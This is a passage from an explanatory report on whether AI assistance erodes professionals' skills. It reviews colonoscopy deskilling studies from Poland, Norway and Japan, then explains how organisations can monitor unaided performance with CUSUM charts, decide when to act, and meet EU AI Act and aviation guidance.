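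Critics add that the other outcomes did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination went from 0.54 to 0.43, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.01. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at 0.06. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The average for all adenomas fell, as the ADR did, and the fall narrowly missed significance, so it is weak evidence against a decline. The figure for advanced adenomas is imprecise, with a confidence interval extending about half the original rate in either direction. Taken at face value, it suggests that the doctors were mostly missing smaller adenomas, which matter less to patients.

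### Lost skill or changed habits

The decline was so fast that fading skill is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period partly because experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much on their own in that time. Osmani uses the same point against them, asking whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months or had only changed habits. If the AI did cause the decline, a change in attention is more likely than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

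They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking growths, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. These experiments show that people search differently when they have an aid or expect one, but not that the habit lasts when they know the AI is off.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. If that had happened, other outcomes should have improved, but none of those in the Polish study clearly did. In a letter printed beside theirs, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov make the opposite guess.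 They point out that current systems don't warn doctors who inspect too quickly or leave part of the lining unseen, and they fear that doctors will wait for the AI to mark a growth and stop searching systematically.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied to these letters in December 2025. They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field now needs trials to test whether the effect is real, with close attention to comparison groups and changes over time. They agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the loss might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see and that the study did not count. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly classes the finding as a "signal", its term for a result from a single study or a design open to other explanations.

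### Norway: before, during and after

Mori also co-authored the Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen et al., 2026). It followed 13 doctors at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven between 100 and 1,000. The AI was GI Genius, sold by Medtronic.

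The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the lining) of 5 millimetres or more. It used this measure instead of the ADR because the Norwegian quality registry records it without waiting for laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
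| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| All (13) | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI (odds ratio 1.43, CI 1.11 to 1.84), but there is no clear sign that the gain lasted. Their detection rate was 31.9% before the AI and 36.3% after its removal, but three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the later average depended mainly on colleagues who had found more polyps from the start. After accounting for which doctor did each examination, the odds ratio was 1.03, which is almost no change.

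Among the experienced doctors, three had lower polyp detection rates after the AI was removed than before, and three had higher rates. The largest fall was from 36.1% to 28.5%. The largest rise was from 14.3% to 27.7%, for a doctor who did only 47 examinations in the last phase. We would expect an even split like this if nothing had changed.

This trial has a planned design and more than twice as many examinations without AI as the Polish study, but it also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of AI can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed over the years. The less experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase came on average 17 months after those in the first, and people usually improve in that time. If they would have reached 38% through practice alone, their 36.3% would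 represent a hidden loss.

The mix of patients changed here too. The share of the experienced doctors' patients who were under surveillance because of earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. Doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, compared with 27% of those who come because of symptoms, so this change alone would lower the detection rate by about 0.8 points, most of the 1.1-point fall. The odds ratio of 0.93 is not adjusted for this change, because the researchers adjusted for patient characteristics only where the phase itself had shown some effect.

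The trial also had only six doctors, all experienced. With about 1,050 examinations in each phase, it could reliably detect only a fall of at least 5 or 6 percentage points. The lower end of its confidence interval, 0.76, corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The analysis also includes only doctors who took part in all three phases, so it cannot show how any who dropped out performed.

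This outcome may not capture the kind of loss that the Polish results suggest, because polyps under 5 millimetres did not count. If AI makes doctors overlook small adenomas, this measure would miss much of the effect. Doctors also judged size by eye, against an instrument of known size, so a doctor who began to round sizes up would seem to detect more. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that overestimated sizes partly explain why the less experienced doctors had higher rates than the experienced ones in every phase.

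Finally, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have depended on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked or ignored it. Some found the sound alerts particularly disturbing. People who ignore an aid are unlikely to lose skill because of it, so the trial provides less evidence about doctors who rely on one.

### Japan: AI in half the rooms for three years

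Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it, so the doctors alternated between working with and without AI, much as the doctors in Poland did, but for three years. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to patients examined without it who had similar recorded characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group.

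The study followed detection over time with a cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of how far results lie above or below a target. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving in the examinations they did without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

The study covers more doctors than the other two, 53 according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Each doctor therefore averaged about 44 examinations without AI over three years, too few to track individual doctors. The researchers also excluded 70% of the nearly 19,000 patients who had a colonoscopy in that period, including patients examined by novice doctors. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that developers of the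 AI system were on the research team.

All the doctors worked with AI, so the study cannot show how much they would have improved without it. Three years of practice, feedback and new equipment might have raised their detection more without AI than it rose in the study. The result is good evidence against a steep fall like the one in Poland, which would have shown up over three years, but much weaker evidence against a small loss hidden by ordinary progress.

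Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also point out that cancers in the Japanese data made up 1.8% in the group without AI and 0.7% in the group with it. For adenomas with severely abnormal cells, the figures were 4.6% and 3.0%. Henry and East suggest that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

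The counts in Okumura and colleagues' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) make the difference look smaller. In groups of equal size, doctors found 72 severely abnormal adenomas with AI and 79 without. The percentages fit these counts only if they are shares of the growths found, roughly 2,400 with AI and 1,700 without. AI helped doctors find many more small growths, which alone would make serious ones a smaller share. The gap in cancers, 16 against 31, is harder to dismiss, since chance would produce one that large only about 4 times in 100. Okumura and colleagues answer that these cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so doctors would have seen them with or without AI, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unrecorded way.

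### Whether the Polish and Norwegian results conflict

One study reports a significant decline and the other does not, but that alone doesn't mean they disagree. What matters is whether their estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Odds ratios are easier to compare as logarithms, and the standard error of each can be recovered from its confidence interval:

standard error = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) / 3.92.

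On the natural log scale, the Polish estimate of 0.69 becomes −0.37, with a standard error of 0.132, and the estimate of 0.93 for the experienced Norwegian doctors becomes −0.07, with a standard error of 0.099. The difference is 0.30, with a standard error of √(0.132² + 0.099²) = 0.165. The estimates are therefore about 1.8 standard errors apart, slightly short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100.

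The published intervals are probably too narrow. Both analyses let each doctor start from a different level but seem to assume that everyone then changed by the same amount, and the doctors' results varied a good deal in both countries. The conflict is therefore probably weaker than the calculation suggests.

Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an odds ratio of 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98). For a doctor who starts at 28%, that would mean a fall to between 24% and 25%. But this method assumes that the true effect is the same in both studies. If the effect is allowed to differ between countries, the average is 0.81 (0.61 to 1.09), which is compatible with no loss. Two studies are too few to show which method is right.

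The studies also differ in ways that could produce different true effects.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 53, including some with low detection rates |
| When doctors worked without AI | On alternate days, during the months of AI use | After the AI had gone | In other rooms, during three years of AI use |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | Adenoma detection over time |
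| Did AI help while it was on? | About 3 points, not significant | No | Yes |
| Change without AI | 6.0-point fall | 1.1-point fall, not significant | No decline |

Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a habit of attention better than a lost skill. But the other studies give some reason to doubt the timing explanation. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they did not decline. The experienced Norwegians had also performed about 180 examinations each with AI, compared with about 39 for each Polish doctor, though the Polish figure leaves out screening examinations and the first weeks of use.

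All three studies are consistent with a modest loss of detection skill in some doctors, mainly for small adenomas and mainly while they are using AI. They are also consistent with no loss at all, if the Polish fall was due to patients, workload and chance. A general fall of 6 points is harder to defend, because it would probably have been visible in Norway and almost certainly in Japan.

### When the AI gives a diagnosis

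Some systems mark polyps and also estimate whether each one is an adenoma. An estimate that comes after the doctor's own judgement and before the laboratory's answer might teach the doctor what to look for. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, looked for such learning in 2,855 polyps that 30 doctors in Montreal had judged by eye between 2021 and 2025. When doctors had the AI's help, their odds of being right rose by 3.4% a month (CI 2.0% to 4.9%). When they judged alone, the odds rose by 1.1% a month, but the confidence interval (−0.3% to 2.5%) includes zero.

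Over a year, a doctor who began at 75% would reach about 82% at the first rate and 77% at the second. Only aided performance clearly improved, despite the word "upskilling" in the title. That improvement could reflect better software or doctors who learned when to trust the AI, and neither would help them with the AI off. The unaided figures don't show a decline or establish an improvement.

The comparison also includes 12 doctors, out of 30, who never used the AI for a diagnosis, so the unaided trend partly describes doctors who could not have learned from it. *Computer-assisted versus unassisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, which covers the same project, reports that 17 of the 30 were trainees and that AI use depended on whether the room had it and the doctor wanted it. A more informative analysis would follow only the unaided judgements and compare the 18 users with the 12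 non-users, separating trainees from specialists.

The more direct sign of a lasting gain comes from training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared Polish doctors who had trained with AI that marks growths with others who had trained without it, and reported better quality measures in the later work of those trained with AI. However, the study used existing records and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

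### A trial that would settle the matter

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in different orders. This would remove the Norwegian problem of a fixed order, but if AI does harm skill, the doctors who start with it will carry the harm into their period without AI. Comparing clinics that have AI with clinics still waiting for it avoids this. Of the designs in the previous section, random assignment needs the fewest assumptions.

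The trial would recruit clinics that don't yet have AI and record a year of ordinary examinations at each. Half the clinics, chosen at random, would then get AI while the others waited. Clinics with AI would use it only on randomly chosen days, as in Poland, so that the researchers could see how doctors do without it while they are still using it. After six months, the researchers would remove AI completely from a random half of those clinics, as in Norway. The trial could help distinguish between the likely explanations because they predict different results.

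| Explanation | Clinics still waiting | AI clinics, on days without AI | Clinics that lose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors lose skill | No change | Detection keeps falling | Recovers slowly, with practice |
| Doctors rely on the box | No change | Detection falls quickly, then levels off | Recovers within weeks |
| Patients or workload change | Detection falls | Falls by the same amount | No recovery linked to the removal |
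| AI does no harm | No change | No change | No change |

The clinics would need to record inspection time, the reason for each examination, and the size and laboratory result of every growth, including serrated lesions, all of which the earlier studies left out. At every stage, each doctor would also watch the same set of colonoscopy videos without AI and point out the growths, so a change in the clinic's patients could not affect the score. Outside reviewers could watch recordings of real colonoscopies, without knowing when each one took place, and judge how much of the bowel the doctor brought into view. A doctor who scores as well as before on the videos but brings less of the bowel into view can still recognise growths and has changed habits.

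The size of the trial depends on the smallest loss worth detecting. If each doctor performs 100 examinations without AI before it is introduced and another 100 without it afterwards, the intracluster correlation is 0.03, and doctors' underlying rates in the two periods correlate at 0.8, then detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, as in Poland, would take about 27 doctors with AI and 27 without. Detecting a fall from 28% to 25% would take about 110 in each group, or 44,000 examinations in all. Assigning whole clinics would raise these numbers somewhat, because colleagues' rates tend to change together.

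Trials on this scale are feasible. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) mentions a large study that randomly assigned AI to whole groups in routine practice, though it measured the benefit of AI while it was in use. Asking some clinics to wait is also easy to justify, since the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against these systems in 2025. Zhou's hospital tried one for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and did not keep it.

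## How to run continuous monitoring and decide when to act

An organisation that uses an AI system for years needs to notice a decline in people's abilities soon after it starts, and a single study is not enough for that. The organisation needs regular measurements of how well people work without the AI, a rule set in advance for when to raise an alarm, and someone with the authority to respond when it is raised.

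Monitoring results can come from ordinary work and from scheduled tests. Software can switch the AI off for a small share of ordinary tasks, perhaps 2% to 5%, deciding at random as each case arrives. These tasks give results from real work all year round, but they show little about which part of a skill has declined. To find that out, a panel of perhaps 30 people can take a scheduled unaided test, at intervals that depend on how fast the skill is likely to fade. The test should include errors planted in the AI's output and a task that people have to take over from the AI halfway through. The panel needs some newcomers every year. Where working without AI would be dangerous, all the results have to come from testing the panel in a simulator.

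### The cumulative-sum chart

Suppose a hospital group has 25 doctors who perform 10,000 colonoscopies a year, and it switches the AI off for a random 5% of the procedures, or 500 a year. Before the AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients, as in Poland. The group wants to know quickly if their detection rate without AI falls to 22.4%.

Comparing yearly averages would be a slow way to detect a decline, and a good spell could hide a bad one. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the Japanese colonoscopy study also used, is updated after every case. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, trace the chart to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page and describe two versions. The simpler one keeps a running total of observed minus expected results. In the hospital group, each patient with an adenoma would add 1 − 0.284 = 0.716, and each patient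 without one would subtract 0.284. The total wanders around zero if nothing has changed and drifts downwards if detection has fallen, but this version has no limit to show when the drift is too large to be chance.

The other version supplies that limit. It gives each examination a score for how much better the result fits the lower rate than the old one:

- adenoma found: ln(0.224 / 0.284) = −0.237
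- no adenoma found: ln(0.776 / 0.716) = +0.080

The chart adds each score to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. If the first five examinations find nothing, nothing, an adenoma, nothing and nothing, the total goes 0.080, 0.161, 0 (because 0.161 − 0.237 is negative), 0.080, 0.161. The group raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 3. When the total reaches 3, the results since it was last zero are about 20 times (e³) as likely under a rate of 22.4% as under 28.4%.

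While the doctors still find adenomas in 28.4% of patients, the average score is 0.284 × (−0.237) + 0.716 × 0.080, or about −0.010, so the total stays close to zero. Once the rate falls to 22.4%, the average is 0.224 × (−0.237) + 0.776 × 0.080, or about +0.009. Dividing the threshold of 3 by the unrounded 0.0093 gives a wait of roughly 320 examinations. The average wait is shorter, about 230, because the total cannot go below zero, so an early run of detections leaves no deficit to make up.

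### Early warning, false alarms and pooling

A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. The table shows approximate averages for the hospital group, and individual waits vary widely.

| Threshold | Examinations before an alarm, after the fall | Time at 500 a year | Examinations between false alarms | Time at 500 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 3 months | 540 | 1 year |
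| 3 | 230 | 6 months | 1,900 | 4 years |
| 4 | 340 | 8 months | 5,900 | 12 years |
| 5 | 450 | 11 months | 17,000 | 33 years |

Each step up in threshold adds about 100 examinations of delay and makes false alarms about three times rarer. The right threshold depends on what a group does when an alarm goes off. A group that rechecks its data can tolerate a false alarm every year, but one that withdraws the AI probably cannot.

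Sibanda and Sibanda faced the same choice with records of newborn babies in poor condition five minutes after birth at a Bristol hospital. For first-time mothers, a threshold of 1 would detect a 50% rise in the odds of this outcome after 710 deliveries on average, with a false alarm about every 1,730 deliveries. A threshold of 1.5 would take 1,300 deliveries on average to detect the same rise, with a false alarm about every 4,420. They chose the lower threshold because the outcome was so rare that, with a less sensitive chart, the hospital could have slipped back to its old, worse rate unnoticed.

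The figures for the hospital group also depend on knowing its old detection rate exactly. The Polish baseline rested on 795 examinations, so it is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. If the true rate had been 26% all along, a threshold of 3 would produce false alarms about three times as often. Collecting a longer baseline therefore matters as much as choosing the threshold carefully.

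Pooling workers' results shortens the time needed to detect a decline. Each of the 25 doctors does only 20 AI-free examinations a year, so a chart for one doctor would take more than 11 years on average to detect the fall. Individual charts make more sense where each person does many unaided cases. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* describes charts that update after each operation instead of waiting for an annual assessment, and *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* applies the method to senior physicians who collect eggs for fertility treatment.

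But a pooled chart can miss a decline that affects only some people. The average score becomes positive only when the group's rate drops below about 25.3%. If each affected doctor loses 6 points, at least 13 of the 25 must be affected for the rate to drop that far. A decline among only the eight newest doctors would probably set off no alarm for years. A sensible compromise is to keep one chart for everyone and another for those who trained with the AI. Sibanda and Sibanda warn against splitting the chart much further, because each extra group has fewer cases and adds its own false alarms. Pooling across sites has a similar problem. Hospitals differ greatly in how many patients they treat, as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* points out, so one large hospital can dominate the chart.

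The patients can change too. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a version that scores each case against that patient's own expected result. In the hospital group, finding no adenoma in a patient with a 40% chance of having one would add 0.115 to the total, while finding none in a patient with a 20% chance would add 0.056. The adjustment depends on how well a model predicts those chances. Sibanda and Sibanda found that their model fitted poorly, so they charted first-time mothers and other mothers separately instead.

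### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the rate has probably changed, but not why. Sibanda and Sibanda recommend checking the data, then looking for a cause, then restarting the chart. For the hospital group, the next steps would be to compare patients and inspection times with the baseline, test the panel early, and look at any site without the AI.

Because of regression to the mean, the cases that trigger an alarm make the decline look larger than it is. In Bristol, the chart for first-time mothers raised two alarms in 2005, after stretches in which 0.93% and 0.95% of babies were in poor condition. The rate for the whole year was 0.81%, against a baseline of 0.60%. After the second alarm the rate fell to 0.52%, although the researchers were analysing old records and nobody had acted on the alarms. The group should estimate the size of the decline from cases collected after the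 alarm.

The report that follows should cover the four dimensions of severity, because each affects a different decision. This example report uses invented results for the hospital group.

| Dimension | Finding | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Unaided detection down 4 points on 600 new examinations (95% CI: a loss of 8 points to a gain of 1) | Whether to collect more data before acting |
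| Breadth | Nine of 25 doctors, seven of whom trained with the AI | Whom to retrain, and whether to change training |
| Function lost | Most still recognise growths on video, but miss half of those the AI fails to mark | Whether staff can still act as a check on the AI |
| Recoverability | Four of the nine back at baseline after a month of AI-free lists | Whether practice is enough, or the group needs outside teachers |

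The depth alone would not justify much, since chance could explain it. The finding about unmarked growths is more worrying because it affects examinations whether the AI is on or off. The group would need to find the same weakness in a second test before treating it as established.

### When a decline matters

Some confirmed declines do little harm. Suppose the group no longer runs AI-free examinations, but outages leave its doctors without the AI for 2% of the 10,000 examinations. If their unaided rate has fallen by 6 points, they find an adenoma in 12 fewer patients a year (200 × 0.06). If the AI raises detection by 8 points in the other 9,800 examinations, they find one in 784 more patients. On these figures, outages would have to affect more than 57% of examinations before the loss outweighed the gain.

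The result depends on the 8-point gain. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues note in the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) position statement *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* that randomised trials found higher detection with AI, but a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in ordinary practice found no improvement. Without a gain, the net effect is the 12 lost detections.

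Lost skill may also do more harm when the AI misses an adenoma than during outages. Suppose the AI fails to mark the only adenoma in 5% of the aided examinations, or 490 patients. At full skill the doctors spotted 80% of these themselves, and now they spot 50%. They therefore lose another 147 detections, 12 times as many as they lose during outages.

| AI's gain, with doctors at full skill | Extra detections | Net of outages | Net of outages and unmarked growths |
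|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 784 | +772 | +625 |
| 1 point | 98 | +86 | −61 |
| None | 0 | −12 | −159 |

A useful AI can therefore make up for a large decline in skill, but a marginally useful one cannot if people also have to catch its errors. This is another reason for the panel to include planted errors. If it tested only unaided work, it would measure the skill that matters in the 12 cases, but we would learn little about the 147.

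Counting detections doesn't show how failures are distributed. If every hospital relies on the same supplier, their outages may all happen on the same day. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies until the system is back, so its doctors may never need the fallback skill. A pilot or an intensive-care nurse has to carry on at once.

### How much skill a firm would choose to keep

*Managing the Human Fallback*, which came up earlier for its account of staff turnover, models a firm deciding how much skill to keep in reserve. *Managing the Human Fallback* puts a worker's skill s and the AI's capability α on the same scale from 0 to 1. The AI fails with probability π, and the worker then does the job alone and produces s. When the AI works, output is

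α + δh(s − α),

where h is the share of the work that the firm routes through the worker and δ is how much the worker's involvement affects the result. For a worker less able than the AI, s − α is negative, so involvement lowers today's output. It pays off only through future skill, which changes in each period by

(1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s),

where γ is the speed of erosion and φ the speed of learning. Skill holds steady when the term in square brackets is zero, which means h = γ / (φπ + γ).

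With the paper's illustrative values, γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, a worker must stay involved in 57% of the work to maintain their skill level if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 97% if it fails 2% of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, preserving the skill requires more worker involvement, while the firm needs the skill less.

The firm in the model therefore aims for a target level of skill and lets anyone above it decline. The target depends on how often the firm expects the AI to fail later, not on how good the AI will be when it works. In the paper's illustration, the AI's capability starts at 0.5 and the firm expects a later failure rate of 35%, which gives a target of about 0.25. If the firm expected 30%, the target would drop to 0.08, and at 10% the firm would stop investing in skill. The firm spends most on its weakest workers because they are the cheapest to bring up to the target.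 If workers can leave for a rival that teaches them more, firms have a reason to invest in stronger workers too, though they may invest less overall if workers care little about what a job teaches them.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't predict how any real firm will behave. The model also leaves out the situation that did the most damage in the hospital example, because it assumes that anyone less able than the AI on average can only lower its output. Real people can catch some of the AI's errors even if they make more errors themselves, provided they err on different cases. The firm in the model also counts only its own revenue and wages, so it ignores the harm to a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed during an outage. A hospital that followed the rule could therefore keep less skill than its patients would want.

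### Skills that can be let go

Even with those corrections, it makes sense to let some skills lapse. Few people regret that accountants no longer add long columns by hand, and practicing an unneeded skill takes time from needed ones. A skill is a reasonable candidate if, when the AI system is down, the work can wait or another system can take over, and if people don't use the skill to check the AI or to learn something more advanced. Detecting small adenomas unaided doesn't qualify yet, because doctors still have to notice what the AI fails to mark, but it might eventually.

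An organisation that lets a skill lapse should do so openly, unlike the accounting firm, and keep a few people who can still teach it. It should also review the decision when the AI changes.

For skills worth keeping, Aouad and colleagues recommend remedial training and deliberate friction in the AI tool so that people keep making an effort. *Managing the Human Fallback* gives the example of Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. The last resort is to withdraw the system, which Mori and colleagues say clinics may consider if monitoring reveals unwanted consequences.

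### The cost and fairness of testing

Monitoring means withholding an aid that may be useful. If the AI adds 8 points, the 500 AI-free examinations result in 40 fewer detections a year, more than three times the number the doctors would lose in the outages. Cutting the share of AI-free examinations to 2% reduces this loss to 16 detections a year but lengthens the average wait for an alarm, at a threshold of 3, from six months to 14.

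Two changes would reduce the need for examinations without AI. First, once there is good evidence that the AI prevents cancers, the group can rely more on the panel's test, which uses recorded cases and so puts no patient at risk. Until then, an examination without AI remains accepted care. Second, the AI could run silently while the doctor inspects a stretch of bowel, then show its marks before the doctor moves on. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists protocols like this, in which people commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. This would give an unaided result in every case and still let the patient benefit from the AI. However, doctors who expect the AI's support may look less carefully, so the group would still need some examinations with no AI.

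Workers have reason to fear how their scores will be used. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that pilots' operational data needs protection from "commercial exploitation or punitive use". Without such protection, monitoring can itself damage a skill, as when pilots avoid hand-flying so as not to trigger alerts. An independent office could hold individual scores, show each person their own, and give managers only group results. Managers would see an individual's score only if it was so low that the person would endanger others. Staff and managers should agree on that threshold, and on the retraining that would follow, before the first test.

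### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't require anyone to measure people's unaided skill. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how to establish that competence, so an organisation might point to a training certificate from before it introduced the AI. Test results showing that its overseers still catch planted errors would be better evidence. These duties don't yet apply. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

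The Act's separate duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025. According to DNV's *Why AI literacy matters now*, it requires providers and users of AI to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that could affect it. Staff who know a lot about AI may still be unable to do their tasks without it.

Aviation guidance goes further. Under the "de-skilling" objective in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, applicants should assess the risk that users lose skills, provide ways to retain them, such as practice in a controlled environment, and evaluate at the end of the training whether proficiency is still adequate. They should put more effort into this for systems with more authority. This comes close to a withdrawal test, but it is guidance rather than law, and it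 doesn't require a baseline or repeat evaluations at fixed intervals.

Binding rules are still in development. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had yet to publish its responses to comments, and a second proposal will link the specifications to existing aviation rules. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a third issue of the guidance, which extends it to advanced automation. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority (2026) lists skill fade as a risk of AI and suggests critical-thinking exercises in recurrent training, which involve no measurement. For now, the firmest legal duties in aviation remain the licence checks and recent-experience rules. Regulators wrote these for flying, and they do not cover most of the mental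 work that AI takes over.

In medicine, the ESGE statement is the closest equivalent. It recommends that clinics monitor indicators such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI, and 92% of the experts who voted agreed. Detection rates during AI use measure aided performance, so a clinic could follow this advice and still miss a decline in its doctors' unaided ability. Mori and colleagues add that a "washout period" without the AI might be needed to see its effect on that ability. ESGE presents all of this as expert opinion because prospective studies were lacking, and states that its guidance is not a legal standard of care.
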